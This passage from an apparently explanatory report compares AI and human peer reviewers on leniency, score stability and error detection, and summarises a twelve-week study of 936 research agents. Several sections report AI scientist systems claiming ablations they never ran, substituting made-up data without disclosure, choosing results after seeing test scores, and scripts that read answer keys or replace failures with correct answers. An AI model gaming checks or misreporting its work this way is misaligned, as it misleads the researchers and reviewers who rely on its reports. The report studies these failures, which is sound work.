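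All three AI reviewers of this paper rated their confidence 5 out of 5, while the human reviewer chose 3. This matches Anand's finding that all 751 AI reviews had the maximum confidence score, compared with a human average of 3.5. The AI reviewers gave this score even when they contradicted each other, so organisers cannot use it to decide which reviews to trust.

Anand suggests using disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty instead, and sending experts the papers that Gemini scored at least 5 and GPT-5 scored at most 2. There were 62 of these, about a quarter of the total. Under the conference's rule, such a paper could reach an expert only if Claude gave it at least 4, a full point above Claude's average, so most probably never did. Reviewing these 62 papers would have taken less expert time than reviewing the 79, but no human would have checked the papers that all three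 models scored highly.

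## Are AI reviewers too lenient, and are their scores stable?

Some AI reviewers are too generous, but others are harsher than people. Gemini's high scores at Agents4Science fit the common complaint about generosity. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI models rate the same 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. The strictest model rated 7% of them "weak accept" or higher, and the most generous rated 99% that high. Leniency therefore depends on the model, prompt and threshold and is not inherent to AI review. It is also the easiest fault to correct, but correcting it does not make a reviewer better at telling sound papers from unsound ones.

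### The evidence from ICLR 2024

The best-known evidence of leniency concerns human reviewers who used LLMs, not automated reviewers. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024) studied all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024. It used GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, to estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews were written with AI help. This estimate allows for the detector's false alarms, measured on reviews from before ChatGPT existed.

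They compared scores from reviews of the same paper, so the paper's quality could not explain a difference. AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

Russo Latona and colleagues estimated how AI-assisted reviews affect acceptance by matching each paper that had exactly one such review to a paper on a similar topic with only human reviews. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if they were borderline.

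These comparisons control for the paper but not for the reviewer. Reviewers chose whether to use an LLM, and those who did may have been more generous to begin with. The detector also cannot show whether the LLM influenced the score or only polished the text. The randomised ICML 2026 trial found no difference in scores, but it could have missed an effect this small because so many reviewers ignored the policy they were under. On ICML's six-point scale, 0.14 points would shrink to about 0.08.

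King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, still cite this study for the worry that AI reviews show "excessive leniency". The study cannot support a claim that broad, because the effect was small, the LLMs dated from 2023, and nobody measured how the LLMs would have scored the papers on their own.

### Same papers, different models

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Jizhou Guo) gave twenty models the same 24 submissions to ICLR 2027. The conference had not yet decided on them, so no model could have memorised the decisions. The rating scale ran from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance).

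| Reviewer | Share of ratings that were 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen | 8% each |
| Eight GPT models | 0–29% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

A test of Opus would have found it far too lenient in February and too strict in September. The sample is small, but the result held up on papers that Guo drew at random. Of 183 such papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Of 60, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. Neither newer model accepted any paper that the older one had rejected.

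Ratings also depend on how the model is asked for them. Gemini 4 Argon rated 33% of papers 3 or 4 in Guo's test, but Leysen and colleagues found that it rated 80% of theirs at least "weak accept". Paper quality probably doesn't explain the gap, since Guo's sample had a larger share of highly rated papers than the conference as a whole. Guo told the models that most submissions are not accepted, asked for a full review before the rating and used a high reasoning setting. Leysen and colleagues got the 80% figure by asking for ratings alone, on a six-level scale, with almost no reasoning. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

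Some models give harsh reviews even to work that leading journals have published. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four LLMs to review 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100% on the same articles.

The sixfold difference is between one mild model and three severe ones. Of the 605 harsh recommendations, the mildest model made 35 and the harshest made 200, which leaves 370 for the other two. Neither of those can have made more than 200, so each made at least 170 and was harsh about at least 85% of the articles.

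It is harder to say whether the three were too severe. Journals often ask for major revisions, and Hamroun's only human benchmark is that journals eventually accepted the articles. A fair comparison would have human experts review the same published versions without knowing that a journal had accepted them.

### Three kinds of error in a score

"Too lenient" and "unstable" describe different errors, and they need different remedies. Suppose a paper deserves a score of *q*. An AI reviewer's score for it on one run can be written as

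score = *q* + *b* + *e* + *n*

where *b* is a constant offset that applies to every paper, *n* is random variation that changes from run to run, and *e* is an error about this particular paper that the model repeats on every run. Calibration means measuring *b* on papers with known human scores and subtracting it. Averaging several runs shrinks *n*. Neither removes *e*.

In a hypothetical example, a sound paper deserves a 6, an unsound one deserves a 4, and the acceptance threshold is 5.

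| Reviewer's only fault | Scores for the sound and unsound papers | After calibration | After averaging nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 points to every paper | 8 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 8 and 6 |
| Varies between runs (standard deviation 1.5) | 6 ± 1.5 and 4 ± 1.5 | No change | 6 ± 0.5 and 4 ± 0.5 |
| Never notices the unsound paper's flaw | 6 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 |

If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the variable reviewer accepts the unsound paper about 25% of the time on a single run, but only about 2% of the time when nine runs are averaged. The reviewer that misses the flaw gives both papers the same score, so no adjustment to its scores can separate them.

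### Correcting a constant offset

An offset does no harm if one model reviews every paper and the conference accepts a fixed share, because the ranking stays the same. Human offsets do distort the ranking, because generous and harsh people review different papers. But an AI reviewer's offset matters a great deal when the threshold is a fixed score, and it could account for much of the false acceptance rate of 0.52 for The AI Scientist's reviewer.

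Calibration can make even very different versions of a model agree more often. By their own ratings, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict on 32 of 56 papers. When Guo instead counted a paper as accepted if it was in the top 30% by a version's own percentiles, the two versions agreed on about 46. Two random selections of that size would have agreed on about 32.

However, any correction has to be measured again for each new model version, and even the gap between the same two versions depends on which papers they review. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 68 percentage points on Guo's main sample, 44 on a second batch and 14 on papers from the previous year's conference. But *Large language models in peer review* (2026), which Guo cites, found that thresholds fitted to each model's scores on ICLR 2025 papers also worked for ICLR 2024.

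The offset may also depend on whether a human or an LLM wrote the paper. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers favoured LLM-written papers, whichever model reviewed them. A correction based on human-written papers would then be too small for LLM-written ones.

Opus 5.5 is stricter than Opus 4.6 partly because it finds more to criticise, not only because its threshold changed. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews, then had GPT-6.1 Sol rate each paper from the remaining criticism alone. GPT-6.1 Sol put at least 35% of the papers on the accept side when given Opus 4.6's criticism, but 1% when given Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 had listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Most of these weaknesses seem to be real, since GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the paper's text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. They don't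 necessarily justify rejection, though, because a careful reader can find many small faults in a good paper.

### How much do scores vary between runs?

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured random variation directly in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026). They generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, with ten runs per paper under identical conditions. Voss reports in *56.5% Score Drift* (2026) that the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score on all ten runs for 56.5% of papers, compared with a percentage in the low thirties for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

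Voss's conclusion that AI review lacks the most basic requirement of a reliable evaluation is too harsh, because over ten runs a model has many chances to give a different score at least once. If GPT-6 Sol's scores for each paper without ten identical scores were split evenly between two neighbouring values, two runs chosen at random would still match on 76% of all papers. If only one of the ten runs differed on each of those papers, two random runs would match on 91%. The variation was also small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

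Two runs of the same Opus version ranked papers with a correlation of 0.87 or 0.94. Human reviewers agree with each other less. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two.

This comparison favors the models, because rerunning a model is like asking the same person to review a paper again. Comparing different models with different people is fairer. Leysen and colleagues found rank correlations between models of 0.15 to 0.66, so even the pair that agreed least was not far below the human figure. The human figure may also include reviews written by AI. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-generated text, that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026.

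Verdicts are less stable than scores when many papers lie near the threshold. Guo ran four models twice on 22 to 24 papers each. On the second run, each Opus version changed its verdict on one paper, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on three and Gemini 3.8 Flash on five. Flash changed 21% of its verdicts, which is close to the 23% of papers on which the two NeurIPS 2021 committees disagreed, although those committees consisted of different people.

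Averaging scores over repeated runs is an easy way to reduce random variation. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging ten runs cuts it by about two-thirds. *PaperScorer* (2026), which tested how well models predict acceptance, treats GPT-5.4's results as stable but warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's have several points of noise without averaging.

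Stability can also be a bad sign, because a reviewer that gives every paper the same score is perfectly consistent but doesn't separate good papers from bad ones. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used LLMs to grade research by AI agents, and GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade on all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the intermediate decisions, Astra was perfectly consistent because it failed every submission. Similarly, Astra gave 90% of the papers in Guo's second batch a rating of 2.

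### Errors that calibration and averaging leave behind

Qin and colleagues (2026), whom Guo cites, brought an LLM reviewer's scores much closer to human scores without making it much better at telling which papers people preferred. When they added guidance for area chairs to its prompt, the average gap between its scores and human ones fell from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

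Guo's calibrated Opus and Gemini versions show the same pattern. Accepting the 30% of papers each version scored highest made the versions' decisions match more often but did not significantly change their balanced accuracy against the human scores.

An automated reviewer can agree with human preferences and still miss unsound work. Hamroun tested detection by planting one serious flaw in the method or statistics of each journal article. The four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. One model had recommended major revision or rejection for all 200 original articles, so that verdict could not distinguish the flawed versions from the originals. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that LLM reviewers gave inflated scores and failed to detect errors. Showing them a paper's figures raised the scores slightly and made detection worse.

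In the earlier conference experiment, 78 of the 79 human reviews also missed planted flaws, so the AI detection rates are no reason to prefer an average human reviewer. But a single model reviewing thousands of papers will miss the same kinds of flaws in every paper that has them.

Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested this in December 2026 with eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the eight-model panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, the study's standard for accuracy.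 Discussion therefore removed some of the disagreement that an area chair might have taken as a warning.

Wei and colleagues also had nine AI systems read a paper's reviews and decide whether to accept it. In one case, after reading AI-written reviews, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews, a majority agreed with the conference. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

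The gap between these two figures probably overstates the weakness of AI reviews. Adjudicators who read the human reviews could predict the outcome more easily because the conferences had based their decisions on those same reviews. The 11.2% also doesn't measure leniency, because it counts every unanimous disagreement with the conference, in either direction, and the nine adjudicators may have been right in some of those cases.

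The figures show that unanimity among AI adjudicators is weak evidence. If nine adjudicators each independently disagreed with the conference on a quarter of papers, all nine would disagree with it on about four papers in a million. The actual adjudicators were far from independent, partly because they had all read the same reviews. Baumann and colleagues call excessive agreement among AI reviewers a "hivemind" effect and give it as one reason not to use them to produce reviews.

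### What a strict prompt costs

A stricter prompt often corrects an AI reviewer's leniency, but it can also make the reviewer wrongly reject more papers. Lu and colleagues found both effects when they told o4-mini to reject papers if uncertain. At the error rates they measured, among 100 submissions of which the conference had accepted 32, the strict prompt would accept about 18 fewer of the 68 rejected papers than the basic prompt and reject about 8 more of the 32 accepted ones.

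That is a good trade-off for a conference that has to reject most papers for lack of space. It is worse for a first screening like the one at Agents4Science, where humans did not review the papers that the AI reviewers rejected.

Telling a model how strict to be may also not work. Guo told the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to rate papers so that roughly the top 30% would get a 3 or 4. Opus 4.6 then gave 92% of the papers a 3 or 4, up from 82%, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%. Each model saw one paper at a time, so it had no direct way to keep to a quota. It is more reliable to score a whole batch of papers first and then set the threshold.

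The strictest models can reject excellent papers even without a special prompt. Guo also gave the models papers that had won awards at major conferences in 2025 and 2026, excluding those that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 16 of the remaining 20, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 18 of 20. A more lenient threshold that accepted the award winners would also have accepted many ordinary papers. Astra's percentiles separate accepted from rejected ICLR papers fairly well, but its median percentile was 59 for the award winners and 58 for the ordinary submissions.

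## Which flaws do AI reviewers miss, and does access to code and data help?

A stricter threshold does not help with flaws that the reviewer never notices. The best systems of mid-2026 find about 70–80% of planted errors that a careful reader could spot in the text, but they are worse at noticing what a paper leaves out. Discrepancies between a paper and the work behind it are even harder to detect. Reviewers detect these much better when they have the code and logs (records of what the software did), but they still miss many and raise false alarms.

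### What a reviewer would have to see

| Flaw | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text | The abstract gives an accuracy of 84% and the results table gives 81% | The manuscript |
| Weak design or statistics | The researchers tuned their own method carefully but not the one they compare it with | The manuscript, plus knowledge of the field |
| Gap between paper and code | The paper describes a separate test set, but the code also trains on it | The code |
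| Result that nobody obtained | The paper reports an experiment that never took place | The logs and saved results, or an attempt to repeat the work |

A text-only reviewer, human or AI, cannot detect the last two flaws if the text is consistent. Suppose two projects produce identical manuscripts, but in one of them the code trained the model on the test data. The reviewer has the same input in both cases, so flags each with the same probability, *p*. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are then both *p*, and the balanced accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *p*)/2, or 0.5. A better model or a stricter prompt can change *p*, but not the balanced accuracy.

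Real manuscripts sometimes contain hints of a flaw. A result may look too good, or the description of the method may become vague just where the code does something odd. A reviewer can reasonably be suspicious of such a paper, but some honest papers also have surprising results, and a reviewer cannot tell the two apart from the text alone.

AI scientist systems sometimes report work they have not done. Jr. AI Scientist, for example, reported some ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) that it had not run. LLM reviewers have also approved fabricated papers.

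### Errors that are visible in the text

In tests with known errors, *recall* is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds, and *precision* is the share of its criticisms that are right.

Some tests use real mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. The errors came from retraction notes and PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers. All had been acknowledged by the papers' own authors, and 32 had led to retractions. SPOT excludes errors that a reader could find only with outside data or code, so it covers only the first two rows of the table above. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

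Those scores are now out of date. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 of the same papers, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single call to the model found 55.2% of the errors. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which splits a paper into segments and has the same model check each one at length, found 89.7%.

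The rise from 21% to 90% overstates the progress, though. The 21.1% covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. When given four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. Jayaram and colleagues also used a looser standard for a match than Son and colleagues did. Some of the retraction notes may also have been in Gemini's training data or accessible to PAT through Google Search.

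Other tests use planted errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite passages of ICML 2025 papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) altered or deleted text in psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used new preprints in astrophysics and machine learning.

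| Test | Material | Best recall | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 83 papers, 91 real errors | 21% | o3 |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 26 papers, 29 real errors | 90% | PAT, with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error | 39% | GPT-5, with ten guesses |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers with planted errors | 72% | OpenAIReview, with GPT-5.5 |
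| Litvak | 10 papers, 100 planted errors | 71% | GPT-5.5 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 papers, 177 planted errors | 71% | Skepthical, with several models |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 papers, 180 planted errors | 81% | GPT-5.5 |

The FLAWS score is low partly because Xi and colleagues threw out the easy errors. They had the model that planted each error look for it, and kept only the errors it failed to find. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 wrote passed all the filters. The score is also out of date, as are the other 2025 models' scores.

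Even the 2026 tests used models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced with GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. The new models may well find more errors, although in Litvak's test Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and the older Opus 4.6 found 59. Litvak warns against reading much into small gaps.

All these tests may also overstate how well AI reviewers detect errors. SPOT contains only errors that somebody had already noticed. In the tests that use planted errors, LLMs wrote most of them, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that an LLM may tend to plant mistakes that other LLMs can easily detect.

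### What they overlook

Missing information was the hardest thing to notice in Litvak's test. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public plan made before the study) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system raised the possibility that the researchers had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, as a careful reviewer would have. Omissions are harder to find than contradictions because there are no two passages to compare, so the reviewer has to know what the paper should include.

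AI reviewers also had trouble catching small changes to formulas. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best system caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of edits such as a flipped sign or a changed subscript. A reviewer may have to redo the derivation to notice such an edit. Some of the planted errors may not have been true errors, though. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 by hand and judged two invalid and five ambiguous, mostly changes to numbers or to empirical claims.

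Different models miss somewhat different errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than the best single model, but combining the models' comments also combines their false alarms.

Human reviewers miss serious errors too. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an experiment on this in the slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). His team made three variants of one paper, each with a major error in the main text, and 78 of 79 human reviews missed the planted error. GPT-4, now a very old model, consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when steered towards it, and never found the third.

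### How many of the criticisms are wrong?

A reviewer can raise its recall simply by making more criticisms. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers in finding its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Many may have been, since the original papers had flaws of their own.

SPOT's precision figure has the same problem. About 15 of every 16 criticisms by o3 did not match a known error, and Son and colleagues counted these as false. They doubted that many were valid, because experts who examined a few cases found that the criticisms contained mistakes typical of students.

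Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms more directly by also having each system review the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false, though that figure leaves out tentative criticisms and does not count ambiguous ones as false. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. For the stronger systems combined, 30% were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

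Zubeldia and colleagues' check of the mathematics may have favoured their own system, Skepthical. They used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which criticisms were false, so any mistake the module tends to make could count against other systems but not Skepthical.

Authors who have used these tools report many false alarms. Google offered PAT to authors before the 2026 deadlines of ICML and STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Over 90% of survey respondents found it helpful, but only 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual. A common complaint was that PAT wrongly declared a proof incorrect. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview, their group's system, online and found that 109 of the 283 comments users voted down were false positives. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so this does not give an overall error rate.

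### Letting the reviewer calculate

"Access to code" can mean that a reviewer may write and run its own scripts, even if it never sees the authors' code. These scripts can help find errors within the manuscript, such as percentages that do not add up or an equation that does not follow from another, but they cannot show what the authors' software did.

Zubeldia and colleagues compared a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the same model with the same detailed instructions. Skepthical goes further, with separate modules that must run calculations and read the cited papers.

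| Field and reviewer | Citation errors | Numerical errors | Mathematical errors | General errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Astrophysics: Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Astrophysics: Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Machine learning: Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 84% | 78% | 69% | 72% |
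| Machine learning: Claude Code | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Machine learning: Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |

The tools significantly improved Claude's detection of numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics papers, but made no significant difference in machine learning, where papers contain fewer calculations to check. Reading the cited papers helped in astrophysics but not in machine learning, probably because the models already knew the machine learning literature well.

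Access to tools helps only if the reviewer uses them. When Zubeldia and colleagues told Claude Code only to write a referee report, it ran no scripts and found 29% of the astrophysics errors, fewer than half as many as with detailed instructions. Even with those instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. The prompt also matters when a model is called only once. With a shorter version of the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors, almost as many as Skepthical.

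### Failures that the finished paper hides

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four failures. The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training.

**Benchmark choice.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to test its method on. When The AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory did not favor easy datasets, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

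**Data leakage** occurs when information from the test data gets into training. Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that had learned the true rule should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels. The AI Scientist reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it made up, not because it had looked at the labels. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

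**Metric misuse.** Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid measures of success and arranged the data so that results looked better on one. They found no sign that either system favored that measure, but the choices were still arbitrary. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, but it usually reported both when the order was reversed.

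**Selection after the fact.** A researcher who tries many methods on the test data and reports only the winner overstates how well it works. To see whether the systems do this, Luo and colleagues gave them five candidate experiments and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist picked that candidate in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the swap, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%.

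A paper that reports only the best of several experiments can look the same as one from a team that ran a single experiment. Luo and colleagues therefore tested whether an LLM auditor would do better if it saw more than the paper. For each type of failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and planted the failure when too few projects had it naturally. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project from the paper alone, and again with the logs and code.

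| Failure | Detected, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about as often as guessing would be, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage. Luo and colleagues had introduced the leakage by changing the code and logs, so the paper itself would have contained little or no evidence of it.

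The 30% false alarm rate is a serious drawback if most projects are sound. If 10% of projects had a given failure, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 projects and wrongly flag 27, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, and a current model would probably use the code better. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the logs or the code helped more, because the auditor received both.

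Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. This seems right, provided someone examines them, as an agent did with the code at Agents4Science.

### Comparing a paper with its code

Reading code is itself difficult. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code from bug reports and published attempts to reproduce results, and used GPT-5 to create another 543. In a typical case, the paper describes one way of normalising the data and the code uses another. The collection excludes ordinary programming bugs.

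The models received the paper and the code but could not run anything. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies between paper and code. Models did relatively well when the paper described a step that the code lacked, because they could look for each described step in the code. They struggled most with important steps in the code that the paper never mentioned. Code contains many details that papers normally leave out, and a model has to decide which of them matter. Models also did worse on longer codebases.

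Most of the discrepancies the stronger models reported were real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reported discrepancies for 20 papers by hand and combined the valid ones with those they already knew about. Against this list of 129 discrepancies, GPT-5 had a precision of 88% and a recall of 51%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 95% and a recall of 41%. A discrepancy reported by such a model is therefore worth checking, but the absence of reported discrepancies is only weak evidence that a paper matches its code.

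Some newer reviewers also run the authors' code. *FactReview* (2026) presents one such system and reports that it found 76.4% of the issues in a test on 300 papers, and 82.1% of those affecting core claims. The system also searches the literature and checks derivations, so these figures do not show how much running the code contributed.

### A Society of AI Scientists

The largest trial of AI agents checking each other's research is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released on the preprint platform alphaXiv on 19 November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises it in detail. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used language models small enough for other agents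 to repeat the work. The papers, code, reviews and chat logs are all public (Torres, 2026, *The Hallway Track* newsletter, *No. 036*).

One laboratory founded a journal in the final week. Its referees saw only the text and wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If we count an objection to a flawed draft and no objection to a corrected one as right, the referees were right in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%.

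The agent that edited the journal concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". That fairly describes how these referees behaved, but their lack of access to the code doesn't fully explain it. The disclosure was in the text, so a more careful reader could have taken it into account. A reader would need the code to check whether the disclosure was accurate and complete.

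The same editor soon showed what reading code can achieve. When the journal ran out of credit for its referees, the editor read the code of three papers in the queue and found a serious gap between code and claim in each, all within 15 minutes:

- In one study, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- In another, the prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
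- In the remaining study, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Three papers are too few to estimate how often reading code reveals such problems, and nobody knows what the editor missed.

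A guest editor also tested the referees' criticisms by turning 276 of them into scripts and running these on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had labelled major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 labelled minor (20%). The labels were therefore better than chance at identifying which criticisms mattered, but not reliable, since almost a quarter of the criticisms that overturned a conclusion were labelled minor. The other 79 major criticisms may still be valid, because a criticism can weaken a paper without reversing its main conclusion.

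This is probably the best use of a text-only review in the study. The script tests a referee's objection as a hypothesis. This works only if the script represents the objection fairly, so someone has to check that too.

The agents were worse at catching errors they were all likely to make. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. All 21 text-only judge set-ups in the study also failed a simple check using text with scrambled words.

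### What running the code does not settle

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, and their audits reproduced every headline claim they tested from those files. This helps protect against invented numbers. But if a script replaces failures with correct answers, the output file will contain the inflated score, and both the audit and a rerun of the script will reproduce it. The journal's editor found the three problems by reading the code and comparing it with the claims. Neither reading nor rerunning the code can show that the original data are genuine.

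Luo and colleagues warn that their method, which uses logs, may similarly fail when misconduct is more subtle or never appears in the logs.

Sometimes a check shows that a paper and its code disagree but not which one is wrong. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes ARATest, a tool for testing research claims, sometimes by running the original code. In one case, the paper on MMD-FUSE, a statistical method, gave a temperature (a numerical setting) that the released code did not use. The mismatch might have invalidated the result or only been a mistake in the write-up. The researchers classed it as inconclusive because they had set no rule in advance for deciding such a case.

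Code also cannot show whether the conclusions follow from correct numbers. In the agent society, 552 abstracts reported null results, and 68% of them treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so this inference is usually wrong. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Text-only referees can catch this kind of error because the manuscript contains both the claim and the evidence.

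Agents also misread their own experiments. In one case they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests to a server, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The plotted numbers may have matched the files, so to find the mistake a reviewer would have to read the files and consider whether failed requests are evidence about self-improvement.

Finally, a study can pass every check and still contribute little. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (how a model learns new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 papers on the subject from major conferences. They found a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting in 90% of the conference papers but only 20% of the agent studies. In another comparison, two Gemini models rated agent studies and matched human preprints on a ten-point scale. The agent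 studies scored about two points higher for rigour and slightly lower for novelty. The models read only the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory that specialised in structured replications.

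## How do AI criticisms compare with human ones, point by point?

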